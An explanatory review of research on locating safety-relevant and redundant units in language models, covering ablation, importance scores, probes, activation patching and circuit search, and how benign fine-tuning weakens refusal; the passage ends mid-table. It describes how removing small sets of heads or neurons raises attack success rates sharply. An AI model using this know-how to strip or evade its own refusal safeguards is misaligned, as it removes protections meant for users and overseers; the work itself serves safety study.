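# Identifying specialised and redundant units in neural networks, and whether targeted fine-tuning can exploit them

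## What specialised and redundant units are

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Researchers call parts of a trained network specialised if they matter mainly for one kind of behaviour. Other parts seem redundant, because the network works much as before when they are removed. Researchers are now trying to identify both kinds in language models, the networks behind chatbots. They hope to change one behaviour by further training without affecting the others. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 13 billion adjustable numbers, which anyone can download and examine.

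The practical reason is that a chat model can start answering some dangerous requests it used to refuse after a company trains it a little further on harmless material, for example to tutor school pupils. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this for Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues found weaker refusal in 84 of 138 retrained versions of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at first declined to explain how to rob a bank, but offered a plan after training on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers. The same amount of training on maths word problems left the refusal in place.

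If refusal depended on a small, identifiable part of the model, the company could lock that part before further training. The claim that a behaviour depends on such a part is called localisation. Whether labelling parts as specialised or redundant would make this possible depends on how cleanly the parts divide. There are reasons to expect that they don't divide cleanly, some of which predate chatbots.

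### The parts of a network

The smallest part is the weight, a single number by which the network multiplies a signal. A neuron takes many signals, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function *f*, often one that turns negative sums into zero:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the *x*s are the incoming signals, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a fixed offset. The output is the neuron's activation. In image networks, the counterpart is the channel, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the outputs of earlier layers.

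Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token, and adds to that list layer by layer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step as

z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where *z_l* is the list after layer *l*, *a_l* is what the layer's attention adds and *m_l* is what its neurons add. The attention term is itself a sum over attention heads, small modules that each carry information from some tokens to others. One head may copy from the preceding word, another from the subject of a verb. After the last layer the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. This additive design makes parts easy to take out. Delete a head and one term drops out of a sum, while the later layers still receive a usable input.

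A "unit" is whichever part of a network a researcher chooses to label. It can be a weight, a neuron or channel, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in a weight matrix, which is a pattern spread over many weights. Researchers use these terms loosely, which matters when comparing percentages across papers. For example, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for a single entry of a weight matrix, while most other researchers mean the whole neuron.

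Training runs the network on examples, measures its error as a number called the loss, and adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specific dataset. By default it updates every weight, including those unrelated to the new task. Freezing blocks updates to chosen weights. LoRA, a popular variant of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that the model adds to them, so the model's effective weights still change.

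To learn what a unit does, researchers use ablation, which means removing the unit and seeing what the network loses. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) treats this as the counterpart of silencing neurons in neuroscience. Researchers can set the unit's activation to zero, hold it at its average, or replace it with the value it takes on another input, and the choice can change the result. In image networks, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that holding units at their average did more damage than setting them to zero.

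### Four groups and three measures

Ablating for two behaviours at once, safety and general ability, gives four possible outcomes. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, sort units accordingly, and in plainer words than theirs the groups are:

- safety units, whose removal weakens refusal of harmful requests but leaves general ability nearly intact;
- utility units, whose removal mainly harms general ability;
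- shared units, which contribute to both;
- redundant units, whose removal changes little.

A large model has too many units to ablate one at a time, so researchers estimate how much a behaviour depends on each unit. This estimate is the unit's importance score, and they compute it on a set of examples called calibration data.

The shared group is to be expected, because much of what a model needs to refuse a harmful request is ordinary language ability. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for five steps to commit a fraud. To refuse it properly, a model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal, and write a polite reply.

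Three measures recur in this work. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer contains none of the usual refusal phrases, so a model damaged badly enough to produce gibberish would count as unsafe. Cao and colleagues use two language models as judges, with a separate label for incoherent text. Utility is performance on ordinary tasks, usually the average accuracy on a few benchmarks in reading, common sense and school science. The alignment tax is the utility that a model loses when its developers train it to be safe or to follow instructions.

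### Pruning and lesion studies up to 2020

Engineers were pruning networks, or removing parts to make them smaller and faster, long before anyone wanted to label those parts. Pruning had a research literature by 1990. Testing a pruned network can show that it does a task without the deleted parts, but not what the remaining parts do.

Around 2018 that second question became a dispute over image classifiers. Many units in such networks respond strongly to one class of picture and weakly to the rest, and it is natural to suppose that these units do the recognising. Morcos and colleagues put a number on the property:

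selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then ablated units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network for small photographs the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels mattered less, mostly because of the early layers.

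Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides the effect of removing a unit. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Without that unit, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15% and on youth hostels by 23%. Both teams agree that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it, but Zhou and colleagues add that it is a good guide to damage in particular classes. Similarly, a language model unit that serves one uncommon task will look redundant if the utility benchmarks never test that task. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units important for most classes, some for a few, and some for none, which is close to how later work sorts units in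 language models.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalised selectivity, instead of removing units. In one network, reducing average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. So a selective unit is not necessarily important. In safety work, a neuron that is active on harmful requests is only a candidate for an important unit until someone has tested the network without it.

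Early work on specialised and redundant units in language models studied attention heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from an English-to-French translation model. The encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, had 96 self-attention heads. When they removed these one at a time, only 8 made a significant difference, and in 4 of those 8 cases the translations improved. But when they removed heads together from across the whole model, they could remove only about 20% before quality dropped sharply. For BERT, an early language model, the limit was about 40%.

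Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned much further in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model for a loss of 0.15 BLEU, a measure of translation quality on which good systems of the time scored in the thirties. The heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking verb and subject, were the last to be pruned. The two results differ less than they seem to, because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder as they pruned, so the remaining heads could adapt.

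Later work supports both the idea of spare heads and the warning about averages. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention with *H* heads and *F* hidden features to detect. About *H* − *F* of the heads could be removed with little loss, leaving roughly one per feature. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking 3 of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model made it collapse completely.

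### Unused and duplicated units

Michel and colleagues found that the model could lose nearly any single encoder head, but not many heads at once. These findings are consistent because "redundant" covers two different conditions.

An unused unit does nothing on any input that matters, so fine-tuning can overwrite it without loss. A duplicated unit does work that another unit also does or can take over, so it looks unneeded only while that other unit is intact. Suppose a model refuses whenever at least one of two heads signals danger. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both ends refusal. Testing one head at a time would make both look unneeded, and a company that retrained both based on that test could remove the behaviour it meant to protect.

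Some units are truly idle. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead if it is never active during a training step of just over a million tokens. With the recommended setting, more than 30% of neurons were dead, but these models were trained with a penalty that pushes activations towards zero, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary models. Whether a unit is idle can also depend on the text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, in which the effect of zeroing a head could depend on whether the input came from Wikipedia or the code site GitHub.

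The best-documented duplicates are in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads are mainly responsible for writing that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

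They also prove that any test confined to the intact model can fail, because a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activations, gradients and effect when removed alone. They therefore measure each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking put a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To use it, the analyst must already know which main heads to remove.

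Larger models also have a kind of backup. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, partly making up for the loss. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off units at random and so makes redundant copies useful.

There is a rival reading of these results. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, found one or two neurons in each that carry about half of the verdict, and turned that signal down in steps. If *λ* is the strength of the signal (1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal gone, −1 with it reversed), the contribution of a later unit *r* follows a straight line:

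E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A dormant backup would stay flat until the main signal had faded and only then rise. A straight line means that the unit was responding all along. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative for 52 of them. These 52 counteract the main signal in the intact model, and do so less as it weakens. In GPT-2 small, on the same kind of name puzzle, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach behaved this way. Ahmad and colleagues picked the units in the four larger models by the words they promote or suppress, so the proportions are weak evidence about networks in general.

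The difference matters for fine-tuning because overwriting a dormant backup does no visible harm until something damages the main heads, whereas overwriting a counterweight changes the model's answers immediately. Either way, if removing one unit has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the unit is free for other use.

### Units with several functions

Even a perfect test might not sort units cleanly into specialised and redundant, because one unit may serve several unrelated functions, which is called polysemanticity. Voita and colleagues found attention heads in translation models that tracked more than one grammatical relation. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) shows how this can happen in very small models trained to add five-digit numbers. In the model with three heads, each head had its own job. With two heads, several jobs seemed to share a head. With four,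 two heads split one job, and removing one of the pair still raised the loss. All three models learned to add. How neatly the work divides depends partly on the number of units, and large language models are not sized to give each job its own head.

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction, that is, a combination of neurons. Take two neurons that have to record three things about a request: whether it is in French, whether it is harmful and whether it is about chemistry. Draw the three features as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, with the activations of the two neurons as the axes:

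| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activations point along that feature's arrow. When only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the others are each −0.5, which the next layer can cut to zero. This works well as long as the features seldom occur together. A harmful request about chemistry activates two features at once, so the reading for each is only 0.5.

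Ablating neuron 2 leaves French intact, but harmful and chemistry requests then both produce −0.5 on neuron 1, so the network can no longer tell them apart. Neuron 2 is therefore not specific to either safety or chemistry. This is one argument for scoring directions as well as neurons, as Wei and colleagues do. Scoring directions doesn't fully solve the problem, because three arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles. Deleting the "harmful" direction still weakens French and chemistry by a quarter.

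## Scoring how much each unit contributes

Ablation can test a group of units, but researchers must first choose the group, because there are too many combinations to test them all. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer, and those neurons alone form about 60 billion pairs. Researchers therefore rank the units by an importance score and ablate from one end of the ranking. Some scores estimate what the model would lose without the unit. Others only measure how strongly the unit responds, or whether it responds differently to harmful prompts.

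### Choices made before scoring

Researchers have to choose a unit size before they can score anything. Wei and colleagues score single weights. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores a whole row or column of a weight matrix. Li and Kim score neurons and channels.

The size of the unit affects what a search can find. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the parts behind refusal, using units of several sizes. Removing 8.89% of the attention heads raised the attack success rate to 60%, while removing only 0.32% of the neurons raised it to 96%. The two searches differed in coverage as well as unit size, because heads exist only in attention, while the neurons in this experiment came from both attention and feed-forward layers.

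The calibration data define the behaviour being scored. Wei and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection of dangerous requests, and kept the refusals. For general ability, they used Alpaca-Cleaned, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, after removing anything related to safety. Each scoring run used a sample of 128 prompts with their responses. Li and Kim built their two datasets the same way.

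Wei and colleagues also tested whether they needed full refusals to find safety weights. They compared a dataset of complete refusals, which averaged 176 tokens per example, with one that kept only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry", and averaged 49. The two worked about equally well on Llama-2-13B-Chat, so the opening words seem to provide most of the useful information. The choice mattered more for the weights that scored lowest for safety. Removing these from the 7B model changed its resistance to attacks more when they were scored with the short version than with the full one.

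Another choice is which tokens to count. Wei and colleagues use only activations from the response, while *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses only those from the prompt. The choice matters because units that are active while the model reads a request may help it recognise danger, whereas units that are active during the reply may only help it word a refusal.

Finally, raw scores from different layers are hard to compare because some layers have larger values than others. Wei and colleagues rank each weight only against the others in its matrix row. The drawback is that taking the top 5% of every row includes weights from rows that have nothing to do with refusal. Li and Kim instead subtract the layer's average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation of the layer's scores.

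### Scores for weights and directions

Wei and colleagues took two scores from the pruning literature. SNIP estimates how much the loss would change if a weight *w* were zero:

SNIP(w) = average over examples of | w · ∂L/∂w |

Here *L* is −log p(response | prompt), which is small when the model assigns the calibration response a high probability. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss as the weight changes. Setting a weight to zero changes it by |w|, so multiplying |w| by the slope gives a first estimate of the effect on the loss. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1. One backward pass gives the slopes for all weights, so they can be scored without removing any of them.

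The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight is reduced to zero. This is doubtful for refusals that the model wrote itself, because it already gives many of their tokens a probability close to 1. The loss is nearly flat there, so its gradient can be tiny even for a weight that refusal depends on. Yu and colleagues raise a similar concern about a related shortcut, attribution patching, which also assumes linearity that may not hold for complex safety behaviours. Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the effect, so a weight that works against refusal can score as high as one that supports it.

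Wanda needs no gradient. For the weight *W_ij*, which connects input *j* to output *i*, the score is

Wanda(W_ij) = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

where *X_j* lists the values of input *j* over all the response tokens in the calibration data, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the length of that list (the square root of the sum of squares). A weight of 0.1 on an input of length 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 on an input of length 2 scores only 2. The formula follows from simple arithmetic. Without the weight, output *i* changes by *W_ij* times the input at every token, and the total size of those changes is the Wanda score. For one weight removed alone the score is therefore exact, but only for the output of that matrix. It doesn't show whether the change reaches the model's answer.

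The score is also inexact for groups of weights. If two inputs always cancel, their weights can both score highly even though removing both would not change the output. Wei and colleagues reduce one source of error by pruning one transformer block at a time and recomputing the pruned block's outputs before scoring the next block.

A high score on refusals may also reflect ordinary language processing. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest SNIP or Wanda scores on refusals, general ability collapsed along with safety. Researchers therefore compare scores from two datasets before they label a unit. In early trials, SNIP worked slightly better than Wanda for this comparison.

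The same team developed ActSVD to score directions. Let *W* be a weight matrix and *X* its inputs during the calibration responses, so that *WX* contains the outputs. ActSVD looks for a simpler matrix *Ŵ*, built from only *r* directions, that reproduces those outputs as closely as possible:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖² subject to rank(Ŵ) ≤ r

The solution uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the output lies along each. If the columns of *U* are the top *r* directions, then Ŵ = UUᵀW, which keeps the part of *W* whose output lies along those directions and drops the rest. Wei and colleagues prove that no other matrix of rank *r* does better.

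However, the directions that contribute most to a matrix's output may not be the ones that matter most for the behaviour. If, during refusals, the output is ten times larger along a direction used for grammar than along the one that makes the model refuse, ActSVD will rank the grammar direction first. The experiments are consistent with this. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing only the top safety direction out of 4,096 in the weight matrices cut average benchmark accuracy from 58% to 38%.

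### Scores for whole neurons

A feed-forward neuron with activation *a_j* adds *a_j* times its outgoing weights *w_j* to the layer's output, so a neuron with a large activation but tiny outgoing weights has little effect. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) therefore scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of *w_j*. This score also avoids gradients, which depend on the chosen target response and can be noisy. *SafeNexus* (2026) also combines a neuron's average activation with its outgoing weights.

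Li and Kim use variance instead of average activation:

I_j = Var(a_j) · ‖w_j‖²

The variance is taken over the calibration examples. The score is the mean squared change in the module's output from fixing the neuron at its average activation. A unit with a constant activation scores zero, since a fixed number could replace it. Li and Kim apply the formula to attention channels as well as feed-forward neurons.

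Li and Kim compute the variance separately on the safety data and on the utility data, so their formula gives higher scores to units that vary among harmful requests than to units that respond to all of them alike. A perfect detector, with an activation of 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one, would not vary within either set, so it would score zero on both and look redundant. Real activations change from token to token and from prompt to prompt, so the actual error will be smaller.

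Zhao and colleagues define importance as the change in a layer's output when they switch the unit off. For a unit *N* and a harmful query *x*, the score is

I(N, x) = ‖h_without N(x) − h(x)‖₂

where *h* is the list of numbers after the layer. A unit becomes a safety neuron if its score exceeds a fixed threshold on every query in the collection. No reference answer is needed. The rule is strict, though: a unit that matters for requests about weapons but not for requests about fraud will fail it. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) averages a similar score over the dataset, keeps the top neurons in each layer, and discards those that also score high on normal text.

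Switching units off one by one is extremely slow, so Zhao and colleagues compute many effects in parallel. In a feed-forward layer the shortcut is exact. Removing a neuron takes away its activation times its outgoing weights, so the score equals |a_j| · ‖w_j‖, the same quantity as in the vision-language study. In attention they use an approximation:

I(N, x) ≈ ‖softmax((QKᵀ − Δ)/√d) − softmax(QKᵀ/√d)‖₂

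The model uses *Q* and *K* to compute how much each token attends to the others. *Δ* is the removed unit's share of the product of *Q* and *K*, *d* is a scaling constant, and softmax turns the results into proportions that add up to 1. The approximation captures how where the model attends changes, but not the information the model then carries over.

Zhao and colleagues' score measures a unit's causal effect only on its own layer, and later layers may amplify that effect or be unaffected by it. A unit needed for processing English would also pass the threshold on every English query. But such units can't have made up most of the selection, because switching off the selected units destroyed refusal while reducing general ability only slightly.

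*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) ties the score more closely to the behaviour. Other research has found a "refusal direction", a direction in the model's internal numbers that goes with refusing. If *r* is that direction, a neuron's contribution to it at one token is

c_j = a_j · (w_j · r)

A large positive value marks a safety neuron. Unlike the length-based scores, this one separates neurons that push towards refusal from those that push away from it. It measures only what the neuron writes directly, so a neuron that triggers refusal through later layers can score zero. The paper also argues that neurons can't work out which word in a prompt is harmful, because each neuron processes one token position at a time and can't compare tokens. It has to rely on danger signals that attention has already brought to that position. On that view, a search limited to neurons misses the attention step,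 which is the first half of the mechanism.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Another approach is to see which neurons behave differently once a model has learned to refuse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B first to follow instructions and then to be safe. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For each feed-forward neuron they computed

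change score = √( average of (a_before − a_after)² )

where *a_before* and *a_after* are the neuron's activations in the two versions of the model. The average runs over the tokens of the answers. Both versions process the same text, a prompt with the earlier version's answer, so a difference in wording can't account for a difference in activation. The team also used a light form of training, (IA)³, which only multiplies each activation by a learned factor. The neurons' own weights stay as they were, so neuron 500 in one version is still comparable to neuron 500 in the other.

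The change score is only correlational, since a neuron may differ merely because something earlier in the network differs. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the top neurons by patching their activations. Ordinary patching examines a single next token, but a refusal takes a whole answer, so they used what they call dynamic activation patching, which repeats the patch for every token. Each time, they run the safe model on the text so far and record the chosen neurons' activations. They then run the less safe model on the same text with those activations inserted, and add its next token to the text.

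Patching about 20,000 neurons restored over 90% of the safety performance. That is 5.7% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Patching randomly chosen neurons, with the same number from each layer, had no such effect. The result held on three other collections of harmful prompts. Five training runs with different random seeds produced sets of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

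The 90% figure depends on whether one compares the safety scores themselves or the improvement in them. Chen and colleagues used a separate model to score answers, with lower scores meaning safer answers. On the main test, Gemma scored −8.2 before safety training, −13.6 after it, and −12.6 with patching. The patched score is 93% of the safety-trained model's score, but patching produced only 81% of the improvement that safety training did. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it produced about 71%. In Llama-2, patching matched full safety training on the main test and produced about 81% of the improvement on HarmBench.

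Patching also shows only that the inserted activations are sufficient. They come from the safe model, so they already include the effects of all the changes training made in earlier layers. At least eight of the ten top Llama-2 neurons that Chen and colleagues list are in layers 26 to 30 of 32, late enough for such effects to have built up. The words that the ten neurons promote do not help explain refusal either. One neuron promotes food words, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues, who also scored attention, found that switching off safety neurons in the first ten layers was nearly enough to end refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

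Chen and colleagues then applied their method to other kinds of training. The neurons that changed most in safety training were largely the same as those that changed most in training for helpfulness, while training for reasoning involved rather different ones. About 15,000 neurons were in both the safety and the helpfulness group. The team patched only these, in both directions:

| Model | Safe model with helpful activations: change in cost | Same: change in helpfulness | Helpful model with safe activations: change in cost | Same: change in helpfulness |
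|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

A higher cost means the answers are less safe. In all three models, the helpful activations made the safe model more helpful and less safe, and the safe activations did the reverse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness need different activation patterns in the same neurons. If so, the label "safety" or "utility" describes such a neuron poorly, and freezing it would preserve one pattern but impair the other.

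The method needs two matching versions of a model, one with safety training and one without, but companies often publish only the finished version. Chen and colleagues don't know how full fine-tuning would affect the result.

### Probes for harmful prompts

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something about the input from a network's activations. Wei and colleagues trained one for each attention head in Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions, using 420 of each. Over half of the 1,024 probes were more than 95% accurate on instructions held back from training, and the least accurate reached 78%.

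Wei and colleagues removed between 10 and 300 of the heads whose probes detected harmful prompts most accurately. This isolated safety less well than using SNIP scores compared across the two datasets, because the model still refused more often for the same remaining general ability. Heads are much larger units than single weights, which may explain part of the gap. But detection accuracy is also a poor way to choose among heads when half of them can detect harmful prompts. Once one part of the model has identified a prompt as harmful, that information is available to many later parts that don't use it.

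Wei and colleagues took the harmful instructions from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca-Cleaned. The two collections may also differ in style and topic, so the probe may be detecting those differences rather than harmfulness.

Behrouzi and colleagues use a probe differently. They train one classifier per layer on all of its neurons together and take each neuron's coefficient as its score. First they reduce a neuron's activations over a prompt to the highest value, because an average could drown out a response to a single dangerous word:

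h̃_i(x) = max over tokens t of h_t,i(x)

The probe then estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful:

p(x) = sigmoid(w · h̃(x) + b)

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Behrouzi and colleagues standardise the coefficients *w_i* within each layer:

z_i = (w_i − mean of w) / (standard deviation of w)

The method selects neurons with a positive coefficient and a *z_i* above a chosen threshold. It needs only one forward pass per prompt and a linear classifier. It excludes neurons that become less active on harmful prompts, even if refusal depends on that drop in activity. If two neurons carry the same information, the classifier can give most of the weight to either one or split it between them, so a low coefficient doesn't mean that a neuron is irrelevant.

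Wei and colleagues' result concerns heads and classifier accuracy, so it doesn't directly refute this method. The same doubt applies, because a coefficient shows that a neuron helps to predict harmfulness, not that the model uses the neuron to refuse. Behrouzi and colleagues made models much safer by training the neurons they selected, which is good evidence that those neurons are a useful place to add refusal, but weaker evidence that refusal was located there before the training.

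### Units that cover for each other

Backups cause trouble even for scores that do estimate the effect of removal. Take the earlier example of two heads that both signal danger. Let each supply a signal of 1, and let the model refuse at full strength when the total is at least 1:

output = min(1, a + b)

| Units left | a + b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Only *a*, or only *b* | 1 | 1 |
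| Neither | 0 | 0 |

One-at-a-time scoring gives each unit a score of 0, so both are classed as redundant. SNIP has the same problem, even though it scores units without removing them. When the total is 2, small changes to either unit don't change the output, so the gradient for each unit is 0.

Scores such as Wanda, which measure what a unit adds to its own layer, would credit both units, but they would give the same credit to a third unit whose signal of 1 has no effect on the output. With activation patching, a researcher could miss *b*. If a model without safety training has both signals at 0, inserting *a* alone restores the full output, and the researcher could stop there.

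Scoring *a* again after removing *b*, as Gong and colleagues do for backup heads, gives the right answer, because removing *a* now lowers the output from 1 to 0. With three such units, removing only one first would not be enough.

Yu and colleagues avoid having to choose what to remove first by searching for a whole group at once. Such a group is called a circuit if its units together carry out a behaviour. SafeSeek attaches a switch to every unit, controlled by an adjustable number *z_u*:

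m_u = sigmoid(z_u), and the switch is on if m_u > 0.5

The basic search adjusts all the switches together to minimise

D_KL(p_full ‖ p_masked) + λ · Σ m_u

The first term measures how much the reduced model's next-token probabilities differ from the full model's. The second penalises every unit that stays on, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. An on-off switch has no useful gradient for training, so Yu and colleagues run the model with strict on-off values but compute gradients as if the step had a slope of 1. Removing the group of units selected with this approximation raised attack success to 97%, compared with only 21% for the group selected without it.

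Even this search would find only one of the example's two units, because *a* alone reproduces the output and keeping *b* adds a penalty. In studying safety, Yu and colleagues therefore train two sets of switches together. One must produce a small circuit that refuses harmful requests by itself, and the other must leave a large remainder that no longer refuses them but keeps its other abilities. In the example, the remainder can't contain either unit, so the second set identifies both.

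In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit with 0.32% of the attention heads was enough for refusal, but the group that Yu and colleagues removed to end refusal contained 3.03%. Backup heads would produce such a gap. They can't be the whole explanation, because the order was reversed for neurons, with 1.38% in the sufficient circuit and 0.79% in the removed group. The sizes also depend on the penalties chosen for each kind of unit.

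The search needs little compute. It used 100 examples, took about 30 minutes, and can run on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The result is causal because the search runs the model with units actually switched off. However, it returns only one group that works, even if others would too.

### Comparing the scores

A unit's score reflects only the behaviours that the calibration data bring out. Zhao and colleagues scored units separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and found that the safety neurons for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. A company that used only English refusals could therefore leave most of the units behind Thai refusals unlabelled, and then retrain them as if they were not needed.

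Most of these scores have also not been tested on large models. Wei and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues up to 8 billion. Behrouzi and colleagues tested larger models, covering 14 open models from about 1 to 27 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but their probe is one of the methods that give the weakest evidence of causation.

In the table, "local" means that a score measures the effect on a layer or matrix, not on the model's answer.

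| Score | Unit | Cost | Causal or correlational | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight | One forward and one backward pass per example; about 0.2 GPU-hours for a 7B pruning run | Estimated causal effect | Backups, and weights where the loss is flat |
| Wanda | Single weight | One forward pass per example | Causal, but local | Weights that are busy on all text |
| ActSVD | Direction in a weight matrix | Forward passes and a decomposition per matrix; 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour for a 7B run | Causal, but local | Weak signals that decide the answer |
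| Activation variance (Li and Kim) | Neuron or channel | One forward pass per example | Correlational | Steady signals |
| Change in layer output (Zhao and colleagues) | Row or column of a matrix | Very slow one by one; fast with the parallel shortcut | Causal, but local | Units needed for only some harmful requests |
| Projection on the refusal direction (*From Detection to Refusal*) | Feed-forward neuron | Forward passes, once the direction is known | Correlational | Effects that pass through later layers |
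| Activation contrast with patching (Chen and colleagues) | Feed-forward neuron | Two versions of the model, both run for every patched token | Score correlational, patching causal | Earlier changes that produced the activations |
| Probe coefficients (Behrouzi and colleagues) | Feed-forward neuron | One forward pass per prompt and a linear classifier | Correlational | Whether the model uses the signal |
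| Learned switches (Yu and colleagues) | Weight, neuron, head or layer | About 30 minutes on one A100 | Causal for the group | Other groups that would work as well |

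## Sorting scored units into safety, utility, shared and redundant groups

Each unit now has a safety score, based on refusals, and a utility score, based on ordinary answers, and a researcher needs a rule for turning them into a label. The safety score alone isn't enough, because removing the weights with the highest safety scores also ruins general ability. When Wei and colleagues did this in Llama-2-7B-Chat, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would get about 37.5%, because three of the benchmarks have two answer choices per question and three have four.

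Sorting rules therefore use both scores. Set difference and score difference apply to weights, neurons and channels, while orthogonal projection applies to directions.

### Set difference and score difference

For set difference, Wei and colleagues list the top *q*% of weights by safety score and the top *p*% by utility score. They then cross off the safety list every weight that is also on the utility list:

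S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

They label only the weights that remain, but the two lists imply all four groups, since a weight can be on the safety list only, the utility list only, both (shared) or neither (redundant).

Li and Kim use arithmetic on the scores themselves. If *I_S* is a unit's safety score and *I_U* its utility score, they proceed in three steps:

1. Add the scores. The units with the lowest *I_S* + *I_U* are redundant.
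2. Subtract the scores. The units with the highest *I_S* − *I_U* are safety units, and those with the lowest are utility units.
3. Label everything that remains as shared.

An invented example with six units shows how the rules differ. The last column repeats the subtraction with every utility score doubled.

| Unit | Safety | Utility | Sum | Difference | Difference, utility doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
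| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 | −0.70 | −1.55 |
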